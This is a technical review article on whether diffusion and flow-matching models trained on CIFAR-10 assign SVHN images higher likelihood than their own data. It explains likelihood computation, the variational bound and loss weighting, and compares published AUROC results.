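# Whether diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 give SVHN images higher likelihood, as normalizing flows do

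## The failure first seen in normalizing flows

A generative model of images learns a probability density over all images of a given size from a set of training examples. Many such models can then compute the density at any image, called the image's likelihood under the model, even for kinds of images absent from the training set. A normalizing flow computes this likelihood exactly because a flow is an invertible map between images and Gaussian noise. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported that flows trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assign higher likelihood to SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself.

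Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise step by step. They also yield likelihoods, and they fit image data more closely than the flows of 2018 did. If they give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihood than SVHN images, the error probably came from the older models. If they also rank SVHN higher, the problem may instead be the practice of using pixel likelihood to measure familiarity.

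### Likelihood as a test of familiarity

A classifier trained on animals and vehicles returns one of its labels for any picture, even one of a house number. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important potential source of network errors, and demonstrated a measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Nalisnick and colleagues set out to test a remedy based on the same idea, which is to train a density model on the classifier's training inputs and withhold the classifier's prediction wherever the density is low, since the classifier probably had few examples there. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) suggests that a medical system could then abstain or pass the case to a human expert.

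Images from the source the model was trained on are in-distribution, and images from any other source are outliers, or out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a rule that sets a likelihood threshold using in-distribution data and classifies anything with a lower likelihood as an outlier. The rule needs no outliers in advance, but it assumes that in-distribution images have higher likelihoods than outliers. There is some reason to expect this, because training raises the density at the training images, and a density must integrate to one, so it has to fall somewhere else. However, it need not fall at the particular outliers one cares about.

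CIFAR-10 and SVHN make a convenient test because their images have the same format but almost no content in common. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, divided evenly into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. With three colour channels, each image consists of 3,072 numbers. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from Google Street View photographs. Its description on Academic Torrents lists 73,257 digits for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 easier extras, in ten classes, one per digit.

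### Log-likelihood and bits per dimension

The likelihood of an image with thousands of pixel values is unwieldy, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns more density to the image. Stored pixels are integers from 0 to 255, but most flows define a continuous density. A continuous model could concentrate unlimited density on the integer values and score arbitrarily well. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the standard fix, which is to add uniform noise to the integers. The average log-likelihood of the noisy data is then a lower bound on the average log-likelihood of the original integers under a corresponding discrete model. The negative of the discrete model's average log-likelihood, in base 2, is the average number of bits per image that an ideal lossless compressor built on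 that model would need.

Dividing by the number of pixel values gives bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / 3,072

Fewer bits per dimension mean higher likelihood. A model that treats all 256 levels of every pixel value as equally likely scores 8, the number of bits used to store each value in an uncompressed image.

### What Glow assigns to each dataset

Nalisnick and colleagues ran their main experiment on Glow, a flow that Kingma and Dhariwal had published earlier in 2018. A flow f carries an image x to a noise vector f(x), and the log-likelihood is a sum of two terms:

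log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here p_z is the Gaussian density of the noise. The second term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Glow builds f largely from coupling layers. Each layer leaves half of its input unchanged and feeds that half to a neural network, whose output scales and shifts the other half. This makes the inverse and the determinant easy to compute.

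MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST is a set of clothing pictures. The images in both are greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels.

| Glow trained on | Evaluated on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform grey image | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random inputs | 15.773 |
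| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.262 |

SVHN images score 1.075 bits per dimension better than CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,302 bits per image, so on a geometric average Glow assigns an SVHN image a density about 2³³⁰², or roughly 10⁹⁹⁴, times that of a CIFAR-10 image. The ratio is so large because a factor of about 2.1 per pixel value compounds 3,072 times. It compares densities at single points, and as Nalisnick and colleagues note, a probability requires an integral over a region. The ratio therefore does not mean that sampling from Glow would produce house numbers more often than animals.

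The histograms show the whole SVHN distribution to the right of the CIFAR-10 one, so the difference in averages is not due to a few extreme images. Overfitting doesn't explain it either, because the gap between training and test images is only 0.078 bits per dimension, a fourteenth of the gap to SVHN, and is in the expected direction. Glow does not assign high likelihood to every unfamiliar input. Random inputs score far worse than any photograph, although a flat grey square scores best of all.

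In the reversed experiment, a Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood than SVHN images, so a threshold would catch them. The failure therefore depends on which dataset the model is trained on. It is a little less strange when the two models' results on SVHN are compared. In the table, the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, encodes SVHN's house numbers almost as compactly as the Glow trained on SVHN does, at 2.389 bits per dimension compared with 2.057.

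The same failure occurred with other pairs of datasets. A model trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST higher likelihood than FashionMNIST, by more than a bit per dimension. Models trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, gave SVHN higher likelihood than their own training data. The ImageNet model also gave CIFAR-10 modestly higher likelihood than ImageNet.

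Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for a cause within the flow. They split the log-likelihood into its two terms and found that SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the Gaussian term, as it should, but much higher on the volume term. SVHN still received higher likelihoods when they trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, so the volume term could not be the only cause. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because the SVHN and CIFAR-10 likelihood curves never crossed during training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap nearly unchanged.

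Their Glow was smaller than the original so that it would fit on a single graphics processor, and it reached 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.35 for Kingma and Dhariwal's. The difference is a tenth of the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the original would be unlikely to close that gap, but the experiment is weak evidence about models that fit much better. The inversion in Glow is well established. Choi and Jang found it independently in 2018, and Bomatter and colleagues described it in 2026 as widely replicated.

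### The same ranking in other models

The paper also tested two other types of model on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each pixel value from those before it and multiplies the conditional probabilities to get an exact likelihood. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, which typically yields only a lower bound on the likelihood. For both models, the SVHN histogram was again to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram.

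The field measures how well a detector performs with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because averages and histograms do not show this directly. The curve plots the share of outliers a detector flags against the share of in-distribution images it flags by mistake, as the threshold varies. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the area equals the probability that the score ranks a random outlier and a random in-distribution image in the correct order, with ties counting one half. When the score is likelihood, the correct order is for the CIFAR-10 image to have a higher likelihood than the SVHN image. According to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and a random one has an AUROC of 0.5.

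An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, and it signals an inverted ranking, in which outliers tend to receive the higher likelihood. A value of 0.1 means that the CIFAR-10 image wins only one draw in ten. Kim and Yoon put flows below that level on this pair. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, measured AUROC for several other models trained on CIFAR-10, with CelebA as a second outlier set:

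| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | AUROC against SVHN | AUROC against CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ (autoregressive) | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Variational autoencoder, 64-dimensional code | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Variational autoencoder, 512-dimensional code | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Single multivariate Gaussian | 0.02 | 0.77 |

A score of 0.02 means that reversing the rule, to flag images whose likelihood is too high, would separate the two datasets almost perfectly. But the CelebA column shows that the reversed rule would do worse than chance on portraits, so choosing the right direction requires knowing which outliers to expect.

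The multivariate Gaussian in the last row inverts the ranking more thoroughly than any of the deep models in the table. It has no layers or latent code, and it records only the mean of each pixel value and the covariances between them. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that the failure comes from a defect of deep generative models.

### What to expect of diffusion models

There were still reasons to hope that diffusion models would do better. They produce far more convincing images than Glow, which suggests that they model the content of CIFAR-10 images better. They are also trained differently. A flow directly maximizes the likelihood of clean images, whereas a diffusion network learns to restore images at many levels of noise. Heavy noise hides the fine texture and leaves only the coarse layout, so the network has to learn something about whole scenes.

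Diffusion models also differ from flows in architecture. Kim and Yoon cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) that studied the failure in flows built from coupling layers and reduced it by changing which pixels each layer copies and which it transforms. Diffusion models have no coupling layers and typically use a U-Net, which processes the image at several resolutions and combines the results. Wang and colleagues note that certain energy-based models, another kind of density model that learns a density without a fixed normalizing constant, do assign lower likelihood to these outliers, though their densities can be inaccurate away from the training data.

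The argument from better pictures is weak, for a reason that Theis and colleagues gave three years before the Glow result. Any density model p can be mixed with a model q that reproduces training images with imperceptible noise, so that 1% of samples come from p and 99% from q. Those 99% look like real photographs, yet the log-likelihood of an unseen image falls by at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, which is 0.002 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. Applied to Glow, this would make nearly all the samples look real but barely change SVHN's lead of 1.075 bits per dimension.

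A similar calculation gives reason to doubt that understanding whole scenes would help much. Identifying which of CIFAR-10's ten classes an image belongs to takes at most 3.3 bits, while Glow uses about 10,600 bits to encode the average test image, so a model could learn the classes perfectly and gain almost nothing in likelihood.

Diffusion models also estimate a density over raw pixel values, as does every model in the two tables. Later work has traced the inversion to the simplicity of SVHN images and their local pixel structure, or to the low entropy of SVHN and the difference between high density and high probability. Most of these explanations do not involve coupling layers or any other component specific to flows. Nalisnick and colleagues raised the possibility that the problem is "a fundamental limitation of high-dimensional likelihoods", in which case diffusion models would have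 it too, however good their samples are.

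## How a likelihood is computed from a diffusion model

A diffusion network estimates the noise in a noisy image and doesn't output a density, so researchers compute the likelihood separately, using one of two methods. One follows a deterministic equation from the image to pure noise and adds up the change in volume along the way to compute the probability-flow likelihood. The other adds up the network's denoising errors to get a variational bound, which is a lower limit on the log-likelihood. Both differ from the loss that most diffusion models minimize in training, and that loss can rank two images in a different order.

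### Adding noise and removing it

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, describe the noising process by how an image x changes over a short time dt:

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

The drift f changes the image deterministically, and g sets how much fresh Gaussian noise dw enters. Time runs from 0, where the image is clean, to T, where it is almost entirely noise. The designer chooses f and g in advance. With f = 0, noise accumulates on top of an unchanged image, which Song and colleagues call a variance-exploding process. Their variance-preserving process has f = −½β(t)x and g = √β(t), so the image shrinks as noise enters and the total variance stays near one. In both cases, the noisy image at time t is x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, so one can sample it at any noise level from the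 clean image x_0 in a single step.

Adding noise to the whole data distribution gives a density p_t for every time t. The score is the gradient ∇log p_t(x), and it points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable most quickly. It is the only unknown in the equation that reverses the process:

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² ∇log p_t(x)] dt + g(t) dw̄

Here time runs backwards from T to 0, and dw̄ is again Gaussian noise. Solving this equation starting from random noise produces new images.

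The network is trained to estimate the noise in x_t from x_t and t, by minimizing the squared error of its estimate ε̂. The best possible estimate is the average of all the noise vectors that could have led to x_t, and dividing this average by −σ_t gives exactly the score. The learned score is therefore s(x, t) = −ε̂(x, t)/σ_t.

### From the score to a density

To get a density from the score, one can begin with the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how p_t changes under the noising process:

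∂p_t/∂t = −∇·(f p_t) + ½ g² ∇²p_t

The first term on the right moves density along with the drift, and the second spreads it out through noise. Since ∇p_t = p_t ∇log p_t, the second term equals ½ g² ∇·(p_t ∇log p_t), and the two terms combine into one:

∂p_t/∂t = −∇·(v p_t), where v(x, t) = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇log p_t(x)

This is the equation for a fluid of density p_t that moves with velocity v, and it contains no random term. If every image follows the deterministic path dx/dt = v(x, t), the images have the same density p_t at every time as under the random process. Song and colleagues named dx/dt = v(x, t) the probability-flow ODE (ordinary differential equation).

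Along such a path the density falls wherever the flow pushes neighbouring points apart. The divergence ∇·v measures how fast it does so:

d/dt log p_t(x_t) = −∇·v(x_t, t)

Integrating from 0 to T gives the likelihood of the clean image:

log p_0(x_0) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·v(x_t, t) dt

In practice, the learned score s replaces the true score in v, and a fixed Gaussian replaces p_T. The resulting formula has the same two parts as Glow's, a Gaussian term for the noise vector and a volume term, but the volume changes continuously rather than layer by layer. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) treat diffusion models as continuous normalizing flows and evaluate their densities this way in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*.

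### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the data are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s², and the process adds noise of variance t with no drift, so f = 0 and g = 1. The noisy data are then Gaussian with variance s² + t, and their score is −x/(s² + t). The path equation becomes

dx/dt = x / (2(s² + t))

and its solution is x_t = x_0 √((s² + t)/s²). Each point moves outward in proportion to the growing standard deviation, so a point that starts two standard deviations from the mean stays two standard deviations from it.

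The divergence in one dimension is the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to x, which is 1/(2(s² + t)). Integrating it from 0 to T gives the volume term, ½ log((s² + T)/s²). The Gaussian term is

log p_T(x_T) = −½ log(2π(s² + T)) − x_T²/(2(s² + T)) = −½ log(2π(s² + T)) − x_0²/(2s²)

When the two terms are added, s² + T cancels, leaving −½ log(2πs²) − x_0²/(2s²), the log-density of the original Gaussian at x_0. For instance, with s² = 1, T = 99 and x_0 = 2, the point moves to 20. The Gaussian term is −5.222 and the volume term is 2.303, and their sum of −2.919 matches the direct calculation.

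Even this correct density can assign outliers a higher likelihood than the data. If the outliers come from a Gaussian with the same mean as the data but a variance u² smaller than the data's variance s², their average log-density under the model exceeds that of the data by ½(1 − u²/s²).

### The divergence, the solver and the pixels

For a CIFAR-10 image, the divergence is the sum of the 3,072 diagonal entries of the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of v with respect to every pixel value. Computing these entries one by one would take 3,072 backward passes through the network at each point of the path. Song and colleagues instead use the Skilling–Hutchinson estimator, which draws a random vector e with mean zero and identity covariance and computes eᵀJe. Its average is the divergence, because the products e_i e_j average to 1 when i = j and to 0 otherwise. For example, if J is a 2 by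 2 matrix with diagonal entries a and d and off-diagonal entries b and c, and each component of e is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the estimate is a + d + (b + c) half the time and a + d − (b + c) the other half, which averages to a + d. Each draw takes about as much compute as one evaluation of v.

The estimator is unbiased, so averaging enough repeated draws can make the error as small as needed. Song and colleagues averaged their CIFAR-10 figures over five runs on the whole test set, which is more than enough for a dataset average. But outlier detection compares individual images, so the error in each image's estimate matters, and averaging over other images does not reduce it.

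A numerical solver follows the path in small steps. Song and colleagues used RK45, which compares two estimates of each step and shortens the step when the estimates differ by more than a set tolerance, in their case 10⁻⁵. Large steps can make the likelihood inaccurate. In the example above with s² = 1, a single step from t = 0 to t = 1 that held the divergence at its starting value would give a volume term of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.347. In an image, a similar error could recur in thousands of dimensions. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) reports that the solver typically needs around 550 network evaluations on CIFAR-10, whereas Glow needs a single pass.

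The calculation can't start at t = 0, because the noise variance falls to zero there and the equations become numerically unstable. The 2020 paper starts at t = 10⁻⁵ and notes that smaller starting times generally give better likelihoods.

Diffusion models of this kind also define a continuous density, so integer pixel values need the same uniform noise u as they do for flows, a step called uniform dequantization. If P(x) = ∫ p(x + u) du is the discrete model's probability for an integer image x, the lower bound holds for each image separately, because the logarithm is concave:

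log P(x) ≥ ∫ log p(x + u) du

The solver can estimate the right-hand side, which is the average log-density of the noisy copies. If the network works with pixel values divided by 256, adding 8 to the bits per dimension converts the result back to the original units. This offset is the same for every image, so it doesn't change their ranking.

Song and colleagues' 2021 paper also used variational dequantization, in which a separate flow learns the noise to add to each image. One then averages log p(x + u) − log q(u | x), where q is the density of the learned noise. This lowered the average CIFAR-10 result by about 0.1 bits per dimension, a tenth of Glow's gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A noise model fitted to CIFAR-10 may help less on SVHN, so uniform noise is the more neutral choice for comparing datasets.

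### What "exact" means

Papers often call the probability-flow likelihood exact. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) apply it to a classifier's internal features and describe it as exact only "up to desirable accuracy". That qualification covers numerical error, but not the separate question of which density the computed likelihood belongs to.

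If the network in the one-dimensional example has learned the wrong variance c², its score is −x/(c² + t), and for large T the same calculation gives the log-density of a Gaussian with variance c². The result is exact for the density defined by the learned equation, even if that density is far from the density of the data.

The 2021 paper by Song and colleagues explains that a trained network defines two densities. One is the density of the images that the random reverse process generates, which cannot be evaluated exactly at a given image. The other is the density defined by the deterministic path equation, which the solver computes. The two are equal if the learned score is the true score of some distribution under the noising process and that distribution becomes the chosen Gaussian at time T. Real networks do not meet this condition exactly. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based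 Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that in that case a small score-matching loss guarantees nothing about the deterministic density, and describes the behaviour of its likelihood as "not well understood".

This matters more for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, because training makes the score accurate at noisy CIFAR-10 images. SVHN and CIFAR-10 images look much alike under heavy noise, but the path from an SVHN image to noise begins under light noise, in a region where the network had little or no training data. A high likelihood for SVHN would still be a property of the deterministic density, because a smooth velocity field defines a normalized density whatever its errors. It would be weaker evidence about the density of the images the model generates with the random process.

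### The variational bound

The bound avoids the solver. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Diffusion Models*, treat a diffusion model as a very deep variational autoencoder whose encoder only adds noise. The negative log-likelihood then has an upper limit made up of three costs:

−log p(x) ≤ prior loss + reconstruction loss + diffusion loss

The prior loss measures how far the fully noised image still is from pure Gaussian noise, and a good design makes it close to zero. The reconstruction loss is the cost of identifying each pixel's exact value, out of 256, from the least noisy version of the image. Because this term deals with integers directly, the bound needs no dequantization. The diffusion loss covers every noise level in between. If v now denotes the signal-to-noise ratio α²/σ², and x̂ is the clean image that the network infers from the noisy one, it is

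L(x) = ½ ∫ E‖x − x̂(x_v, v)‖² dv

This is a sum of squared denoising errors, each weighted by the increase in signal-to-noise ratio that it covers. The squared error in the estimated noise is v times the squared error in the estimated image, so with λ = log v the same quantity is

L(x) = ½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_λ, λ)‖² dλ

This form of the loss weights every unit of λ equally. To estimate the loss for one image, one draws a noise level and a noise vector, runs the network once for each draw, and averages the results over many draws.

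The Gaussian example shows how denoising errors can add up to a log-density. The best denoiser there returns x̂ = s²x_t/(s² + t), and its expected squared error for a particular x_0, with v = 1/t, is

(x_0² + s⁴v) / (1 + s²v)²

Only the first part depends on x_0. Half its integral over all v is x_0²/(2s²), which is the part of the negative log-density that varies with x_0. The remaining terms add up to its constant part, so with a perfect denoiser the bound equals the true negative log-density.

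For trained networks, the bound differs from the probability-flow result. In Song and colleagues' 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, it was about 0.1 bits per dimension worse. The bound is guaranteed only for the density of the random reverse process, so it may not hold for the deterministic one. Song and colleagues found that it did hold in all their experiments for images from the dataset, but this doesn't establish whether it holds for outliers.

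Sampling error can be a larger problem than the gap. Kingma and colleagues proved that the diffusion loss does not depend on how the noise schedule moves between its two endpoints, but the schedule strongly affects the variance of the estimate. They report a variance per image of 0.53 squared bits per dimension for their learned schedule and 31.6 for the linear schedule of earlier models. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 bits per dimension would therefore take about 53 independent estimates with the learned schedule and about 3,160 with the linear one.

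### Why the usual training loss is not the bound

Many diffusion models minimize a simpler loss, introduced by Ho and colleagues in 2020, which averages ‖ε − ε̂‖² uniformly over time steps. People describe it as unweighted, but equal weight per time step is not equal weight per unit of λ, since λ changes at different speeds during the noising process. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, rewrote the common training losses in the form

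L_w(x) = ½ ∫ w(λ) E‖ε − ε̂(x_λ, λ)‖² dλ

In the bound, w = 1 at every noise level. In the simple loss with the widely used cosine schedule, w is proportional to sech(λ/2), which peaks where signal and noise are equally strong and falls on either side. At λ = 13.3, the least noisy level that Kingma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model learned to use, this weight is about 1/390 of its peak. The noise there has a standard deviation of about a sixth of one pixel level, so the loss gives almost no weight to the errors that determine exact pixel values.

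The weights of Ho and colleagues suit image generation. When Kingma and colleagues trained with them instead of the bound, their Fréchet Inception distance, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, fell from 7.41 to 4.0 (lower is better). They suggest that such weights favour coarse patterns and global consistency over fine detail. Likelihood is sensitive to fine detail, so a loss with these weights is a poor substitute for it.

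A two-dimensional version of the Gaussian example shows how the weights can reverse the ranking of two images. Each image has a coarse component with variance 100 and a fine component with variance 1. Image A has an unusual layout and smooth texture, so its coarse component is 2 standard deviations from the mean and its fine component is 0.5. Image B has a more ordinary layout and rough texture, so its coarse component is 1 standard deviation from the mean and its fine component is 2. The table gives the part of the loss that differs between images, first with equal weights and then counting only noise of variance above 100.

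| Image | Coarse value | Fine value | Loss, all noise levels equal | Loss, heavy noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.5 | 2.125 | 1.001 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 2.500 | 0.270 |

With equal weights, A has the lower loss and so the higher likelihood. With heavy noise only, B has a much lower loss than A, although the data, the denoiser and both images are unchanged. Removing the light-noise levels cuts the coarse component's contribution by half and the fine component's by 99%.

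Up to a constant, the last column is the average negative log-density of copies of each image with added noise of variance 100. Kingma and Gao proved more generally that if w never increases as the image gets cleaner, the weighted loss is an average of variational bounds on noisy copies of the image, plus a constant. This result applies to flow matching, a related training method with weight e^(−λ/2), but not to the simple loss with the cosine schedule, because its weight, sech(λ/2), falls towards heavy noise as well as towards clean images.

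The weights used in training can differ from those used in evaluation. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, any positive weights lead to the same score function, so a model can be trained for sample quality and still be evaluated by its probability-flow likelihood or its equally weighted bound. In practice, the training weights determine at which times t the network's errors are smallest. Song and colleagues (2021) therefore used likelihood weighting, which multiplies the squared error of the score at time t by g(t)² and is equivalent to setting w = 1. Combined with a sampling scheme that reduces the variance of the loss, this weighting improved the CIFAR-10 likelihood of every model they tested but slightly worsened the Fréchet Inception distance.

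## Measured likelihoods of SVHN under CIFAR-10 models

Diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 give SVHN images higher likelihood. Four research groups have published five AUROCs for plain diffusion or flow-matching likelihood on this pair, all between 0.064 and 0.180, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. SVHN images score higher under both the probability-flow likelihood and the variational bound. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) reports a contrary value of 0.941, but that value comes from a weighted denoising error and conflicts with the loss curves in the same paper.

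### A diffusion model and a flow in the same study

Kamkari and colleagues made the closest comparison between normalizing flows and diffusion models, training both on CIFAR-10 and testing both on SVHN. The AUROC was 0.063 for the flow's likelihood and 0.064 for the diffusion model's probability-flow likelihood. Under either model, a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image has a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen SVHN image about one time in sixteen.

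Kamkari and colleagues used a neural spline flow, which has coupling layers like Glow's, but each layer transforms its input along a flexible curve instead of only scaling and shifting it. They had also trained Glow but set it aside because its samples contained artefacts. Their diffusion model was a variance-preserving one with a U-Net, trained for 200 epochs, and they judged its samples far better than the flows'. The better samples were one reason to hope for a better likelihood ranking, but the diffusion model's ranking was the same as the flow's.

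For each AUROC, they drew 32,768 images at random from each test set, with replacement. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so many appear several times. These repeats do not bias the AUROC or make it more precise, and a difference of 0.001 is well within sampling error.

Changing the noise process made little difference. A variance-exploding model with otherwise identical training settings had an AUROC of 0.088, up from 0.064. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that its likelihoods are less reliable because the fully noised images never converge to the Gaussian that the calculation assumes, and because the network has to handle inputs ranging from the scale of ordinary pixels to a far larger one. Unreliable estimates would tend to move an AUROC towards 0.5, which is consistent with the small rise.

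### Whether numerical error could cause the inversion

Computing a likelihood takes more approximation with a diffusion model than with a flow, so numerical error could in principle rank SVHN above CIFAR-10. Kamkari and colleagues solved the path equation with 25 steps of Euler's method, which holds the velocity fixed over each step. At each step they averaged 25 random draws of the trace estimator, for a total of 625 Jacobian products per image and about 20 million per dataset. They chose these settings to keep the computation manageable.

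Twenty-five steps is coarse. Their noise process has β(t) = 0.1 + 20t and runs from t = 0 to t = 1, so if the steps are equal, the first one ends at t = 0.04. The noise variance there is

σ² = 1 − exp(−∫₀^0.04 β(t) dt) = 1 − e^(−0.02) ≈ 0.020

The standard deviation is therefore 0.14 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 36 of the 256 intensity levels. A single step crosses all the low noise levels, the ones that determine how much fine detail counts.

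Kamkari and colleagues then repeated the calculation with 500 trace draws and increased the number of solver steps. The estimates became more precise, but SVHN's likelihoods stayed higher than CIFAR-10's. Next they fixed the number of steps at 500 and varied the trace draws. Beyond 25 draws, neither the mean nor the spread of the likelihoods changed substantially. They also recomputed the AUROC while varying one setting and holding the other at 25. It hardly changed for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but for their greyscale pair, FashionMNIST against MNIST, more solver steps made the ranking worse.

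These checks make it very unlikely that a coarse solver or a noisy trace estimate causes the inversion. They don't fully rule out a coarse solver, because even with 500 equal steps, the first step covers noise of up to about four pixel levels. However, two other groups found the same inversion with adaptive solvers, which can take much shorter steps in that range.

### A less extreme value from a released model

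Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, measured likelihood as a baseline for their detector, which masks parts of an image and checks how well a diffusion model fills them in. They used a CIFAR-10 checkpoint (saved network weights) that Song and colleagues had released with their 2020 paper, and computed likelihood with Song and colleagues' code, which uses the adaptive solver RK45. On the full test sets, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.180.

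That is still a strong inversion, but the CIFAR-10 image now has the higher likelihood in nearly one in five random CIFAR-10/SVHN pairs, instead of one in sixteen. Sampling error is too small to explain the difference. Bomatter and colleagues, who compared the same two test sets with a different model, report a 95% interval only 0.01 wide.

Noise in the individual likelihood estimates is a more serious candidate. If the log-likelihoods of each dataset are roughly Gaussian, with means μ and variances σ², then

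AUROC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The fraction is −1.52 for an AUROC of 0.064 and −0.92 for 0.180. Random estimation error increases the variances but leaves the means where they are. To turn the first value into the second, it would have to multiply the total variance by 2.8, so the error variance would be 1.8 times the real variance between images. The RK45 code may well use fewer trace draws per image than Kamkari and colleagues did, but their AUROC barely responded to the number of draws, so noise on this scale seems unlikely.

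The solvers differ too. Kamkari and colleagues' AUROC hardly changed when they went from 25 Euler steps to several hundred, which suggests that the solver matters little, at least for their network. But RK45 can resolve finer noise levels than any of their runs did, so the solver could still have some effect.

Both models may have been trained with the same loss weighting. Kamkari and colleagues list likelihood weighting among their settings, but the formula they give for it is σ_t², the variance of the added noise. Multiplying the squared error of the score by σ_t² gives the simple loss of Ho and colleagues, whereas Song and colleagues' likelihood weighting uses g(t)². If the training code follows the printed formula, the weighting is essentially the same as for the 2020 checkpoints, which predate likelihood weighting. If the code uses g(t)², training gave more weight to fine detail in Kamkari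 and colleagues' model, which could have lowered its AUROC.

The networks are the most plausible source of the difference. Kamkari and colleagues trained theirs for about 78,000 updates, or roughly four hours on one GPU. Liu and colleagues do not say which of Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 checkpoints they used, and those checkpoints cover several architectures and noise processes. Changing only the noise process shifted Kamkari and colleagues' result by 0.024. Neither Kamkari's group nor Liu's scored the other's model, so the cause is still unknown. Running both solvers on one checkpoint would separate the effect of the solver from that of the network.

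### The variational bound

Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, measured the variational bound instead. They used a public CIFAR-10 checkpoint from Improved DDPM, a 2021 diffusion model by Nichol and Dhariwal. They computed the bound with that project's default code, which took 1,000 network evaluations per image. The AUROC against SVHN was 0.091.

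The bound involves no solver, trace estimate or dequantization, so errors in those steps cannot explain this inversion.

The bound also suggests that the inversion is not limited to the deterministic density, because it applies to the random process. Under that process, the log-likelihood of the SVHN images is at least as high as the bound, apart from sampling error. CIFAR-10 images could still have higher likelihood if the bound were much looser for them than for SVHN images. That would be surprising, because the model was trained to reduce denoising errors on CIFAR-10 images, not on SVHN images.

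Heng and colleagues' AUROC of 0.091 may have been computed on either training or test images. It accompanies a histogram of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN training sets, but the same value appears in their main comparison of detectors, where their own method scores test images.

Whether the comparison uses training or test images should matter little. The model has seen neither split of SVHN, so the choice can affect only the CIFAR-10 likelihoods. Training images usually get slightly higher likelihoods than test images, which would raise the AUROC and make the inversion look milder than it is. In Glow, this advantage was tiny compared with the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It could be larger in a diffusion model that had memorized much of its training set, but the CIFAR-10 images in Heng and colleagues' histogram still have lower likelihood than the SVHN images.

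### Flow matching and other continuous flows

The most recent measurement, from 2026, is Bomatter and colleagues' and uses flow matching. In this method, one mixes a noise vector Z and a training image X along a straight line,

X_t = (1 − t)Z + tX

and trains a network to predict X − Z, the direction from the noise to the image. Many different pairs of noise and image pass through the same point, so the network learns the average direction there. These averages form a velocity field. Following it from t = 0 to t = 1 turns noise into images, and following it backwards turns an image into noise. The likelihood then comes from the same formula as the probability-flow likelihood.

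Bomatter and colleagues trained a U-Net on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and set aside 5,000 for validation. They solved the equation with dopri5, an adaptive solver, and compared the test splits of the two datasets. The AUROC was 0.105, with a 95% interval from 0.100 to 0.110. They obtained the interval by bootstrapping, or recomputing the AUROC on many random resamples of the scores, so it includes variation from the choice of test images but not from retraining the network.

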